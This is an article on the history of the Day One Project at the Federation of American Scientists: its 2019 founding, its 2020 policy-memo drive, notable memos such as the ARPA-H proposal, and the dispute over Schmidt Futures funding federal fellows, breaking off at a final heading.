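# The Day One Project: How It Was Founded and Became a Program of the Federation of American Scientists

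## The founders and the plan made at FAS in 2019

The Day One Project collects ideas for United States science and technology policy and develops them into short memos, each with specific steps for some part of the federal government to take. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit in Washington, runs it. Daniel Correa, a former White House official, started it in 2019 to have 100 proposals ready for whoever became president in January 2021. The name refers to the president's first day in office.

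The evidence indicates that the Day One Project began inside FAS. Newcomers could easily mistake it for an independent group that FAS absorbed, because it had its own name, website and list of funders, and its founder later became head of FAS.

### FAS, the White House science office and the election calendar

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in late 1945. According to its own history, they were alarmed by the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and believed scientists had a duty to educate the public about the dangers of the atomic age. Early in 1946 they opened a headquarters in Washington to coordinate local groups that had formed at universities and research sites. One of the founders' first causes was the law that put a civilian commission, rather than the military, in charge of atomic energy.

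Nuclear weapons remained the organization's main focus. Its Nuclear Information Project, under Hans Kristensen, publishes yearly estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals from open sources. The Scoville Fellowship, which places fellows at FAS, calls these estimates the "gold standard" in its profile *Federation of American Scientists*. The other long-running effort was the Project on Government Secrecy, which Steven Aftergood directed from 1991 to 2021. He campaigned against excessive classification and put hard-to-find government documents online. FAS had also worked on biosecurity and educational software, so it had some experience with science policy beyond nuclear weapons. But it was small, with revenue of about $1.5 million in the year to June 2017.

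Ali Nouri, a molecular biologist, was president of FAS by 2018. He had come from the Senate, where he was legislative director and national security adviser to Senator Al Franken, according to Bio Summit's *Ali Nouri* (2018). Nouri led FAS when it took on the Day One Project and stayed until January 2021. His role in designing the project is unclear because FAS's accounts of its origin focus on Correa.

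Correa had worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. As an example of the office's work, President-elect Joe Biden wrote to Eric Lander, his science adviser and nominee for OSTP director, on January 15, 2021, to ask how the government should keep the country able to use "the full power of science and technology" (Aftergood 2021). He also asked five narrower questions. Proposals that others have already worked out in detail are useful to an office that has to answer such broad questions.

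A new administration needs such proposals most but has the least time to write them. About eleven weeks separate a presidential election from the inauguration, and before that the candidates are busy campaigning. In January 2020, four veterans of government, including former White House chiefs of staff from both parties, pointed out in *An Open Letter from the Partnership for Public Service* that the next inauguration was only a year away (Bolten, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020). The Partnership is a nonprofit that works to improve the management of the federal government. Its Center for Presidential Transition (2020), which published the letter, summarized it as a call for President Trump and his Democratic rivals to prepare early.

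Outside groups have no campaign to run, so they can start sooner, and several did before the 2016 election. Noveck and Verhulst (2016) wrote *Encouraging and Sustaining Innovation in Government* that August for a Partnership series that offered the next administration a "management roadmap". *Governing with Foresight* (Kamensky, 2016), the fifth in a set of memos to national leaders, covered how a new president could weigh long-term risks. The Day One Project therefore joined an established genre, but it was new in its subject and in who could write for it.

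### Correa's two earlier ventures

Correa holds law and economics degrees from Yale. He was the first employee of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and worked on Barack Obama's 2008 campaign in Florida before spending four years in the Obama administration. At OSTP he was assistant director for innovation policy and led the development of the president's 2015 innovation strategy, which OSTP published with the National Economic Council. One of its recommendations on innovation within government prompted federal employees to form a network across agencies, according to *GSA Launches New Innovation Adoption Community of Practice* (2021), a notice about a later group that grew out of that effort.

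Correa's next venture, the Federal Innovation Council, served much the same people. The profile *Dan Correa* by the Institute for Progress, a think tank on whose board he sits, credits him with founding the council in 2017 as an initiative of the Partnership for Public Service. The Partnership's page *Federal Innovation Council* says the group convened from 2018 to 2024. Both dates could be right if Correa set up the council in 2017 and its members began meeting the next year, but neither organization explains the difference. Federal News Network's article on the council's formation, *Federal innovators now have a new 'support group' style council*, describes Correa as a strategic adviser to the Partnership and does not call him the founder.

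The council brought together career officials who were trying new methods in their agencies and often felt alone in it. They met monthly, compared notes on topics like procurement and partnerships with business, and advised the Partnership on how to remove obstacles. Josh Marcuse, a co-chairman who also directed the Defense Innovation Board, told Federal News Network that the council would try to keep good programs going when control of the White House or Congress changed. This concern with changes of power links the council to the Day One Project. The council also gave Correa practical experience, before joining FAS, in building a program within a nonprofit with serving officials as its members.

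The second venture, the Technology and Public Policy Project, was a closer model for the Day One Project. It was part of the Cyber Policy Center at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, and Correa led it before he joined FAS. A notice for one of its Washington briefings, on the institute's *Governance* page, gives its purpose as nonpartisan ideas for "whomever will occupy the White House in 2021", in the form of "implementation-ready proposals". FAS later described the Day One Project's 100 proposals as "implementation-ready" too, and both projects were meant to serve whoever won the 2020 election.

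One such proposal, from the Stanford series, is *Compete, Contest and Collaborate* (Manuel, Singh and Paine, 2019), a paper on technological competition with China written for "the administration, Congress and/or the incoming President." The 16-page paper, which has 45 endnotes, sets out the challenge and then a proposal with recommended actions. These include forming a "Tech 10" of allied countries to coordinate technology policy, raising federal research spending from 0.7% of national output to 1% or more, and restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which had once advised Congress on science.

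The Day One Project kept the order of argument and eventually shortened the memos. On its *Day One Project* page, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) asks authors for a challenge, an opportunity and a plan of action, in two or three pages and fewer than 1,000 words. Some early memos were longer. The FAS *Publication Archive* lists a reading time of 30 minutes for a 2020 memo on a national manufacturing foundation.

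The bigger change was in who wrote the proposals. Correa's Stanford project enlisted leading technical and policy experts, while the new one invited ideas from anyone in science and technology through an open call that began with the public launch. Neither FAS nor Stanford says that the new project grew out of the Stanford one, but this is a fairly safe inference from their shared leader, audience and wording.

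### The plan and the people

FAS has not published the original plan, but in *Renewing the Call for Bold Policy Ideas*, Correa (2024) recalled the pitch as 100 actionable ideas "we could deliver to the victor in January 2021". Because the team did not know who would win, it favored ideas that could gain support in both parties. Correa also called a coming election a "policy window", a period when a new or second-term administration is open to outside ideas.

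Joshua Schoop was the deputy director. He has a doctorate from Tulane University and had worked with public agencies and international organizations on innovation strategy and program evaluation. When he took over as director, FAS wrote in the announcement *FAS Welcomes Expanded Leadership in Science, Technology, Education, & Talent* that he had played a vital role "since its inception in 2019". In the same announcement, Correa called him "the person who has been most responsible for so much of its impact". Neither FAS nor Correa calls Schoop a co-founder. Only Correa has the title of founder, although the project's own page says "we" came together with the idea, without naming anyone.

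### Whether the project ever existed outside FAS

The earliest dated evidence is also the best, because it comes from a time when nobody at FAS had a reason to revise the project's history. On February 7, 2020, about two weeks after the public launch, Kearney (2020), in *FAS Roundup*, reposted an FAS newsletter on her blog about the nuclear industry. The newsletter described the Day One Project as "an initiative of the Federation of American Scientists" and named Correa as its director. He did not hold any post at the head of FAS itself until almost a year later.

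Later descriptions are consistent with this. On March 1, 2021, Aftergood wrote of "the Federation of American Scientists' Day One Project". The Federation of American Scientists' *About the Day One Project*, a copy of the project's website from June 30, 2021, opens with the same wording as the newsletter. Its staff list includes people who worked for FAS as a whole, such as the communications manager. That overlap is weaker evidence about the origin, since Correa was by then acting president of FAS and could have merged the teams himself.

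FAS gave its most specific account later in 2021, writing in *FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer* that Correa "joined FAS in 2019 to launch the Day One Project". By that account, the project began after he joined, so FAS did not take it over from an earlier organization. In the same statement, the chair and vice chair of the FAS board praised him for launching the project "at FAS".

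Two later biographies, one from the Institute for Progress and the Good Science Project's *Daniel Correa*, also say that Correa founded the project "at FAS" in 2019. Their wording is almost identical, so they probably come from one biography that Correa or FAS supplied, and they count as one source.

The project could have existed apart from FAS as a separately incorporated body, as an outside group under fiscal sponsorship, or as the continuation of a project at an earlier host. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established nonprofit receives and manages money for a project that lacks its own tax-exempt status. FAS offers this service to others, but its website lists it separately from the Day One Project. None of the accounts above mentions a separate incorporation or a sponsorship agreement.

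Stanford is the only plausible earlier host, but it is a poor fit because the project there had a different name and was still issuing papers under that name on October 17, 2019, the date of the China proposal. FAS does not give the month Correa arrived, so the two efforts may have overlapped.

Nearly all this testimony comes from FAS or from Correa's circle. Company registers and FAS's tax filings would show any separate legal entity, but they have not been checked. Still, a newsletter from the time and consistent later statements are good evidence, and nothing contradicts them.

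The Day One Project can look like an organization independent of FAS. In 2021 it had its own web address, dayoneproject.org, and the site listed a director, a deputy director, a chief of staff and eight philanthropic partners, much as a small think tank's would. According to FAS's biography of its chief executive, *Daniel Correa*, he "founded the Day One Project" before becoming chief executive, but that sentence doesn't mention where he founded it. Anyone who read only that line could reasonably conclude that he had built an organization elsewhere and brought it to FAS.

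### Why sources give both 2019 and 2020

The better date for the founding is 2019, when Correa joined FAS and the team formed its plan. The public launch and the first proposals came in January 2020. On the project's page, FAS has dated the idea to 2019 and its work with outside contributors to 2020.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the earliest memos in its online archive under April 2020, including one on privacy and artificial intelligence and another on federal research spending. Yet the newsletter that Kearney reposted on February 7 already included an invitation to look at both. The April dates are probably when FAS added the memos to the archive.

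The project's own page contains a plainer mistake. On it, the Federation of American Scientists describes a plan "to arm the next presidential administration in January 2020" with 100 proposals. The plan was for the January 2021 inauguration, as Correa confirmed in his account of the pitch, but the wrong year was still on the page in 2025.

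## The first year, from the January 2020 launch to the new administration

The Day One Project launched publicly on January 23, 2020. The organizers wanted to "collect and refine the 100 best S&T [science and technology] ideas" for the next presidential term and session of Congress, and they presented the first 15 at the launch. Luminary Labs, a consultancy that sent two people to the event, described it a week later in *Today's policy, tomorrow's reality*. Scientists, technologists and policy experts attended, with interests that ranged from antimicrobial resistance to 5G networks and the manufacturing workforce.

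Anyone could read the first 15 ideas before submitting their own. Insiders wrote some of the early memos. Correa co-wrote the one on federal research spending with Matt Hourihan of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to the newsletter that Kearney reposted.

### From a web form to a memo

Newcomers joined the project through the Day One Accelerator, an open call that required no policymaking experience. Applicants began with a short online form whose three questions roughly followed the structure of a memo: what is the problem, why does it matter, and what is your idea for taking action?

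The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) first set the submission deadline at February 6, two weeks after the launch, then moved it to March 1 without giving a reason in the newsletter. The reason may have been that two weeks was short notice for people who had never written for the government, but it could equally have been a shortage of good submissions. FAS later wrote of an "overwhelming response" to its call for ideas but did not say how many people applied.

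According to Luminary Labs, the team planned to choose a cohort from the applicants for a 45-day sprint. Participants would have a chance to pitch proposals to policymakers at an event later in the year, and policy veterans would help them develop those proposals from early ideas. Few scientists know which federal office has the authority and money to act on a problem in their field.

At least one memo was published before it was finished. In July, Stack (2020) posted *Harnessing Data Analytics to Improve the Lives of Individuals and Families* as a working paper and asked for comments. It proposed a national data strategy for federal, state and local government.

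The pandemic interrupted this schedule. A sprint that began soon after March 1 would have run into mid-April, while universities and offices across the country were closing. It is unclear whether the first cohort finished its sprint in the planned 45 days or whether the pitch event took place.

The pandemic's effect on the memos' subjects is easier to see. Nine of the memos that FAS dates to before the inauguration mention COVID-19 or pandemics in the title or summary, all from October 2020 or later. One is a plan for a digital platform on which college students and recent graduates would tutor schoolchildren. In November FAS added two memos on medical supplies, one for a national collaborative to make protective equipment and the other for an emergency plan to put local manufacturers to work. Some authors used the pandemic as an extra argument, as in a December proposal for a national program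 in biological manufacturing to combat COVID-19, help the economy recover and address climate change.

### How close the project came to 100

At least 93 memos had been published by January 20, 2021, when Joe Biden took office, according to the dates in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Ten are from April 2020. After a gap of eleven weeks, FAS published 14 more between July and the end of September. It published 17 in October, 15 in November, including one on how to sustain that year's boom in cycling, and 23 in December. The last 14 came in January, four of them on the day before the inauguration.

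More than half of the memos, 51 in total, came after the November 3 election, in time for the transition but too late to influence either candidate's platform.

The true figure may be higher, because FAS's dates can be late. Only ten memos are dated April, but the launch included 15 ideas, so a few of those may have later dates or no entry. Three more memos, dated January 21 and 22, would bring the total to 96. But the 93 include Stack's working paper, which was hardly ready for a president to act on. The team came within a few memos of its goal and may have reached it.

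### Workshops on the agencies

The open call was for people with little or no government experience. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the project also collected advice from more than 250 veteran policymakers over about a year, in workshops held in person and online. The workshops covered the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Patent and Trademark Office, the Federal Communications Commission, the Agency for International Development, and the departments of Energy, Defense, Education and Transportation.

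For each agency, the organizers wanted policies that new leaders could pursue in their first days and months. They also asked what had gone wrong in the past and what scientific and technical staff the agency needed. Participants spoke off the record, which made it easier to be candid, but outsiders cannot tell who made which recommendations or how much the participants agreed.

Some of the published memos deal with the workings of a single agency, so they probably came out of these sessions. On October 14, 2020, FAS released three on the Federal Communications Commission: one on its legal authority over broadband, one on its data, and one proposing a second public meeting each month. On January 15, 2021, FAS published a transition document with more than 25 recommendations for the patent office.

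The project also asked the wider scientific community for help with staffing. A notice on the news page of the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), *Biden Administration*, relayed the project's request for help identifying the 100 most important federal positions for science and technology. A new president has about 4,000 political posts to fill, and a good proposal can stall if nobody is in place to carry it out.

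### The Leadership Council and the claim to be nonpartisan

The project's advisory group, the Leadership Council, consisted of former officials and leaders in science. In September 2020, its co-chairs, John Holdren and Susan Eisenhower, and seven others signed an article in Scientific American, *The Next Administration Must Get Science and Technology Policy Right*. They urged whoever won the election to make science and technology a core priority, rebuild the government's scientific institutions, and prepare new kinds of research for problems such as inequality, climate change and epidemic disease.

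The signatories wrote that they were joining together "on a nonpartisan basis". Their past posts allow a partial test of that claim.

| Signatory | Past public posts | Served under |
|---|---|---|
| John Holdren | Science adviser and director of OSTP | Obama |
| Susan Eisenhower | Energy secretary's research advisory board | George W. Bush |
| Wanda Austin | President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Obama |
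| Ryan Costello | US representative from Pennsylvania | Congress (Republican) |
| Margaret Hamburg | Commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration | Obama |
| Eric Lander | Co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Obama |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency; director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Obama; Clinton |
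| Kathy Sullivan | Administrator of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration; astronaut | Obama |
| Deborah Wince-Smith | Assistant secretary of commerce; assistant director at OSTP | George H. W. Bush; Reagan |

Six of the nine had served under Obama. Three had Republican connections, but only Costello had held a full-time public post as a Republican since the early 1990s, and none of the nine listed a post under Trump. The project's staff also leaned Democratic. In the Federation of American Scientists' mid-2021 staff biographies, one technical editor had sat on policy committees for Biden's campaign, and an entrepreneur in residence had served on the campaign's national finance committee. No biography mentioned work for Trump.

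The claim is true in a narrow sense, since the signatories named both candidates, asked the same of each and endorsed neither. Still, in the fourth year of Trump's term, a call to rebuild federal science was an implied criticism of him, and most of the project's prominent supporters came from one side.

Those connections became more valuable when Biden won, because two of the signatories later directed OSTP. Lander took the post in 2021 and resigned in February 2022 after a White House investigation confirmed allegations of misconduct. Prabhakar became director later that year.

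The council did not endorse individual memos. In March 2021, Prabhakar herself wrote one with Joshua Schoop, the project's deputy director, and two others. *Creating an Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA-L) for the Department of Labor* (Schoop, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) asked for $100 million a year for five years to find new ways of helping workers. According to a note on its cover, the views are the authors' own and not those of the project or its council.

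### A memo on privacy and artificial intelligence

One of the project's earliest memos, *Have Your Data and Use It Too* (Heston and Toner, 2020), proposed that the United States become a world leader in privacy-preserving machine learning. Heston and Toner cited estimates that improvements in AI could add 14%, or $15.7 trillion, to the world's economic output by 2030. But Americans also expected harm from AI, and worried in particular about how companies and agencies used personal data to develop it.

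Privacy-preserving machine learning is a group of techniques for using AI while exposing less of the data behind it. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals can train one model without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own computers and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Another technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to results so that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular person's record was in the data.

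These methods were not yet mature, so Heston and Toner wanted the government to fund research on them, identify compelling federal uses, and create the frameworks and technical standards that others would need to adopt them. None of this required a new privacy law, which made it easier to offer to either party. The techniques address only part of the public's worry, because they can hide personal records from the people who build a model but can't settle whether an agency should build it.

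The summary on FAS's website now addresses the "Biden-Harris Administration". Biden had not yet won his party's nomination when the memo came out, so FAS must have changed the wording later.

In late December 2020, FAS released memos on a public-private partnership for AI research and on a program to help community organizations develop AI systems. On January 5, 2021, it published a proposal for a Fair Artificial Intelligence Research & Regulation Bureau, a federal body meant to ensure that AI benefits all Americans.

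### How much credit the ARPA-H memo can bear

The most prominent result that FAS claims from the first year is a federal agency. In a memo that the archive dates to April 2020, Michael Stebbins and Geoffrey Ling called for a Health Advanced Research Projects Agency (HARPA), modeled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the military. They argued that new treatments are slow and difficult to develop, and that the country relies largely on private companies to turn publicly funded science into products. HARPA would develop platform technologies, which are tools that can serve many treatments, and push projects past the points where they usually stall.

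In late February 2021, Aftergood reported, the project sent Lander a set of proposals in reply to Biden's public letter, offering HARPA as an answer to the question about lessons from the pandemic. That spring Biden asked Congress for $7.5 billion to launch research agencies for health and climate. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the request and referred to the memo. The health department formally launched the health agency in May 2022 as ARPA-H, an independent entity within NIH, according to FCW's *HHS establishes Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health* (2022). By 2024, Correa put its funding at more than $2.5 billion.

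FAS overstated the memo's originality, however. When Ling testified to a House committee in 2022, FAS announced in *Day One Project Contributor Dr. Geoffrey Ling Will Testify Before Congress* that he had "first called for" such an agency in his Day One memo. But the Suzanne Wright Foundation, a pancreatic cancer charity, ran its own campaign for a health agency with the same name and model. LittleSis, a database that tracks the connections of powerful people, holds an undated question-and-answer sheet from that campaign, *HARPA Health Advanced Projects Research Agency*. The campaign had reached the Trump White House by the summer of 2019, before the Day One Project launched.

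Others joined in once Biden was president. A joint letter to him, *HARPA Support Letter* (2021), said that HARPA would "directly address" challenges "at the center of" biomedical research. Both phrases also appear in Stebbins and Ling's summary, so the texts may share a source, but this does not show who borrowed from whom. In July 2021 Lander and the leaders of NIH set out their design in a *Science* article, *ARPA-H* (2021), which names DARPA as the inspiration.

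The memo therefore did not originate the idea. It may deserve some credit for its timing, since it made a detailed case nine months before Biden took office and Lander already knew the project well. But Biden had led the Obama administration's cancer initiative and had his own reasons to want such an agency. There is no good evidence that he would have decided differently without the memo.

### Focused research organizations

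Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques have a stronger claim to the idea in their memo, which FAS dates to September 24, 2020. They proposed focused research organizations to take on scientific and technical problems that existing institutions cannot handle efficiently. Each brings together a full-time team for a few years to build one thing other researchers need, such as a tool or a large dataset. The work is typically too big for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a start-up.

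Large scientific projects with a single goal had been done before, the Human Genome Project being an obvious example. The standard design for smaller ones was new, as was the name. In 2021 Marblestone helped carry out the plan by co-founding Convergent Research, a nonprofit that starts these organizations.

Correa says the memo led to a network of philanthropically funded research initiatives and inspired "a number of new federal initiatives", which he does not name. FAS also kept a library of proposals for further organizations. An excerpt from the Federation of American Scientists' *Why and How Faculty Should Participate in U.S. Policy Making* includes one entry with an author at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so the idea had at least reached scientists inside government.

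The memo's influence is hard to separate from its authors' other work. They had every reason to promote the idea even without the Day One Project, although the project gave them a publisher and an audience in Washington. Private donors paid for the resulting network, so it is weaker evidence that a memo could get the federal government to act.

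## The early funders and the dispute over Schmidt Futures

Private donors also paid for the Day One Project itself. In mid-2021, the Federation of American Scientists listed eight partners on the project's website: Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Schmidt Futures, the Chan Zuckerberg philanthropy, and the Kavli, Kauffman, Gordon and Betty Moore, Lemelson and Ford foundations.

Schmidt Futures is the best known of the eight because of a dispute that began in 2022. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded it with his wife Wendy in 2017 as a philanthropic venture. Journalists and a watchdog group reported that its money was helping to pay people in federal posts through FAS, and critics argued that this gave Schmidt influence over science and AI policy.

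### Who paid in 2020 and who came later

The partner list has no amounts or dates. The available grant records supply some of them, but only from 2020 on, so it is unclear who paid for the team's first months in 2019.

The best-documented early grant is the Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Day One Project policy accelerator and related efforts* (2020), worth $300,000 over two years from August 2020. The Kavli Foundation supported at least one Day One Project memo that year, *A Federal Strategy for Science Engagement* (2020), on how agencies could involve the public in research. The memo doesn't give the amount.

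The Kauffman and Moore foundations also began giving to FAS in 2020, according to Grantable's *Federation of American Scientists*, a compilation of tax filings. Kauffman had given $659,000 by 2022 and Moore $4.8 million by 2024. Those totals cover all of FAS's work, so they don't show how much the project received. The compilation is incomplete, since it leaves out Ford.

The evidence for the other partners is weaker. In February 2021, The Lemelson Foundation's *National Inventors' Day* promoted a Day One Project report on invention but did not mention a grant. The only evidence for Newmark and Chan Zuckerberg is the partner list, which doesn't show whether they gave before 2021.

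Several donors who began giving in 2021 funded fellowships and expert recruitment more than memos. The Gates Foundation made the largest of these grants, committing $1,271,502 in September to a data fellowship at the Department of Education (*Federation of American Scientists, DBA Day One Project*, 2021). The Hewlett Foundation gave $185,000 that month to find wildfire experts for federal agencies. It separately gave FAS $200,000 in general support. The Packard Foundation gave $350,000 for a science policy fellow.

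The title of the Gates grant is also evidence about the project's legal status. It includes "DBA" ("doing business as"), so Gates made the grant to FAS and treated "Day One Project" as a name under which FAS operated.

### Schmidt Futures' part in the launch

Two Schmidt Futures executives, Tom Kalil and Kumar Garg, spoke at the Day One Project's launch in January 2020. Kalil had an interview series, "Kalil's Corner", on the project's website. Both details come from *Working the Refs*, a critical December 2022 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. The group found the speakers' names in an account of the launch that the Day One Project had since removed from its site.

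Kalil was the chief innovation officer at Schmidt Futures. He had been deputy director for policy at OSTP, the White House science office, under Obama, according to *How a New Philanthropy Advisory Firm Aims to Drive Science and Tech*, an article about the nonprofit that he and Garg later left to run. Garg and Correa had also worked at OSTP, so the three men had a professional connection that did not depend on Schmidt's money.

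The best evidence that Schmidt Futures was the main early funder comes from *A Vision for the Future of Science Philanthropy* (Michelson and Falk, 2021), which praised foundations that bring scientists into policy work. Michelson and Falk wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that many science foundations, "led by Schmidt Futures", had supported the project's establishment, but they did not explain whether "led" meant that it gave first, gave most or recruited the others.

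The Tech Transparency Project cited the same essay as evidence that Schmidt Futures led the effort to establish the project. This claim goes further than the essay, which only puts Schmidt Futures at the head of the donors. The group also noted that FAS's 2021 annual report named Schmidt Futures first among its funders. But the order of names is weak evidence, and Schmidt Futures came third on the project's own partner list, after Newmark and Kavli.

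The total the Schmidt family gave would help settle the dispute, but it is not public. Grantable lists one grant, for $373,319 in 2022, from a charity in Eric and Wendy Schmidt's name. Schmidt Futures was a company and did not have to report its gifts to the tax authorities, so the family's total may have been much larger.

### How an outside group can pay for a federal post

The dispute is about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). The act created an exchange of staff between the federal government and state and local governments, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024). Universities and nonprofits can also take part.

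An assignment starts when an agency needs someone's expertise. An eligible outside organization provides the person, and the parties sign an agreement that covers the goals of the assignment, who will supervise and pay the person, and how conflict-of-interest law applies. The person then works at the agency for up to two years. The Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* explains that agencies can make these assignments without the usual federal hiring process. The outside organization can keep paying the salary, which makes assignments attractive to offices with small budgets.

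For-profit companies can't sponsor assignments to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A Delaware limited liability company operated Schmidt Futures, which called itself a philanthropic initiative but was not a registered nonprofit. Schmidt Futures therefore could not send its own people to an agency under the act. FAS could because it was a nonprofit, so Schmidt Futures gave money to FAS, which paid the fellows.

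Schmidt Futures had been interested in the program for some time. According to the Tech Transparency Project, Kalil called it "very underappreciated" in a 2019 podcast interview and noted that companies were ineligible. In 2020 Garg moderated a Partnership workshop on expanding the program's use.

### The Talent Hub

FAS set up the Talent Hub through the Day One Project in 2021 to place experts in federal agencies, and its fellowship began that March. The first fellow, John Whitmer, went to the Department of Education's research agency, where he studied whether AI could score a national school test, according to FAS's *I've always been around people who make a living by caring*.

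According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Impact Fellowship FAQ* (2023), candidates apply to FAS for a particular post. FAS screens and interviews them, then sends a list of finalists to the agency, which holds its own interviews and chooses the fellow. Most fellowships last a year. FAS pays for them with pooled grants from more than 20 donors.

By this account, FAS chooses which candidates the agency sees, and the agency makes the final selection. Unlike in an ordinary loan of staff, FAS also works partly as a recruiter, because it takes on most fellows as contractors for the fellowship. These contractors receive an extra $2,000 a month in place of benefits.

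FAS placed ten fellows in 2021, and the program grew quickly. The FAS *Annual Report 2022* (2022) gives 43 placements across 11 agencies for that year in its Talent Hub section, but 52 in Correa's opening letter. The *Annual Report 2023* (2023) gives 71 for the following year.

### Salaries at the White House science office

On March 28, 2022, Alex Thompson of Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two OSTP employees. According to *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*, a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, he found that more than a dozen people at the office had been associates of Schmidt. He also reported that under Eric Lander, a former member of the project's Leadership Council, the office had tried to have Schmidt's foundation pay some of its staff.

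Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, told Politico that she and other lawyers were "increasingly concerned" about the influence Schmidt Futures could have through people with financial ties to it, The Daily Beast reported. She filed a whistleblower complaint that month.

One of the two employees was Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. In an August 2021 email obtained by Politico, an OSTP official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him and that he would join as a "Day One" fellow. According to a summary by Senator Grassley (2023), a Republican who later investigated, Aidinoff became the office's acting chief of staff after six weeks, and the fellowship and its payments ended then. Some brief accounts give the impression that Schmidt was paying him while he was chief of staff.

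Schmidt Futures replied the same day in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), calling itself "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" that had contributed to the Talent Hub. It wrote that a neutral party distributed the money according to need, and that Schmidt Futures had no control over appointments or policies, which remained fully at OSTP's discretion. It also pointed out that pooled philanthropic money had helped staff federal agencies for more than 25 years.

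The email about Aidinoff seems to conflict with part of that reply. If an official could name Schmidt Futures as the source of Aidinoff's funding, the pool was not anonymous in his case. But the official may have been writing loosely, since Politico found that White House staff sometimes treated FAS and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. Either way, the email does not show that Schmidt Futures chose Aidinoff. The official credited the Department of Energy with arranging the money, and nobody has explained why that department was involved.

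### Two dozen fellows

In December 2022 the dispute spread beyond OSTP. The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows whom FAS had placed in federal posts, including at the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy and Transportation. It argued that Schmidt was exploiting the IPA to "install his allies" across the government. Politico then reported on December 22 that Schmidt was helping to fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials.

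FAS's figures broadly support the number of fellows, but the claim that they are Schmidt's allies needs more evidence. Apart from the two at OSTP, the group names only a few fellows with personal ties to him. Whitmer advised Schmidt Futures and had been listed in professional notices as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow". Lisa Einstein had recently held a Schmidt Futures fellowship. Jonathan Lipman, whom FAS placed at the General Services Administration, was also on Schmidt Futures' staff.

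Lipman's name disappeared from FAS's online roster between March 23 and 29, 2022, around the time of Politico's first report. The group suspected that FAS was hiding the connection. The timing gives that suspicion some support, but FAS later removed another fellow with no known link to Schmidt from the roster, so there may have been an ordinary reason.

FAS answered that the project had more than 20 funders, that each provided less than 30% of the money, and that a firewall kept donors away from placements. The White House denied that Schmidt had influence over its policies.

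The 30% limit is only partly reassuring because FAS, in its 2022 annual report, applied it to its whole revenue. That revenue was $35 million, so one donor could have given as much as $10.5 million. A donor could also pay most of the cost of a single program without exceeding the limit. FAS has not published each donor's share of the Talent Hub's money, which would be a more useful figure.

FAS's published selection process gives donors no role in choosing fellows. But a fellow who also worked for Schmidt Futures, as Lipman did, would have a conflict of interest even if he was chosen fairly.

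### The argument about control and private gain

The strongest support for the charge that Schmidt used FAS to shape policy comes from a project on military budgets. According to the Tech Transparency Project, FAS's 2021 annual report stated that Schmidt Futures had funded an effort to change how the Department of Defense plans its spending. The promised work included a "slate of commissioner candidates" and staff candidates for a new commission, which Congress authorized in that year's defense bill. A donor with investments in defense technology thus paid for a project that would suggest who should sit on an official body. It is unclear whether any of the suggested candidates got a seat.

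Much of the group's other evidence consists of Day One Project proposals that resemble ones Schmidt or Schmidt Futures supported. The project called for an office for the bioeconomy in the Department of Commerce, and a Schmidt Futures report of April 2022 took much the same position. The project also proposed a nonprofit fund that would invest $5 billion of public money a year in technology companies for ten years. Schmidt was backing such a fund, America's Frontier Fund, led by Gilman Louie, who chaired the FAS board.

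Louie's two roles connect Schmidt to the top of FAS. The overlap in proposals is weaker evidence of a connection. People who share a background in technology policy often reach the same ideas, and Schmidt Futures may have chosen to fund the project because it already agreed with it. Some of the overlap also comes from shared authors, such as Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the memo on focused research organizations and held fellowships at both Schmidt Futures and FAS.

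The case for private gain is weaker still. One of the group's examples is a fellow at the immigration agency who worked on AI and immigration policy. Schmidt had invested in Rebellion Defense, an AI contractor that "appears to have contracts" with the same agency, but the report gives no evidence that the fellow was involved in those contracts. Schmidt also invested in so many fields, from clean energy to biotechnology, that almost any technology expert in government would work on something related to one of them.

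Schmidt's influence on AI policy is easier to document, but most of it came through a public appointment rather than through FAS fellows. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that pressed for much more spending on AI research. The commission said its work had inspired hundreds of bills. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Winters (2022) argued that the commission made no specific recommendations to protect individuals from AI, and that some of its members' companies stood to profit from its advice.

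### Senator Grassley's request for records

On January 10, 2023, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Arati Prabhakar, by then the director of OSTP. He asked for a list of everyone at the office on an IPA assignment under Biden, with those paid by FAS listed separately. He also asked for their agreements, the office's communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures, and an account of how the office checked for conflicts of interest. He set a deadline of January 24.

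Grassley sent similar letters to the Department of Energy and the General Services Administration. The letters relied on press reports and did not accuse FAS of breaking the law. He argued that an assignment must serve a "sound public purpose", which excludes the interests of companies and their shareholders, and that the public could not judge whether assignments met this standard without the records.

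No replies from the agencies or findings from Grassley's inquiry are known. Grassley was in the Senate minority at the time and could not force the agencies to answer. FAS continued to place fellows.

### Whether the project began as a recruiting effort

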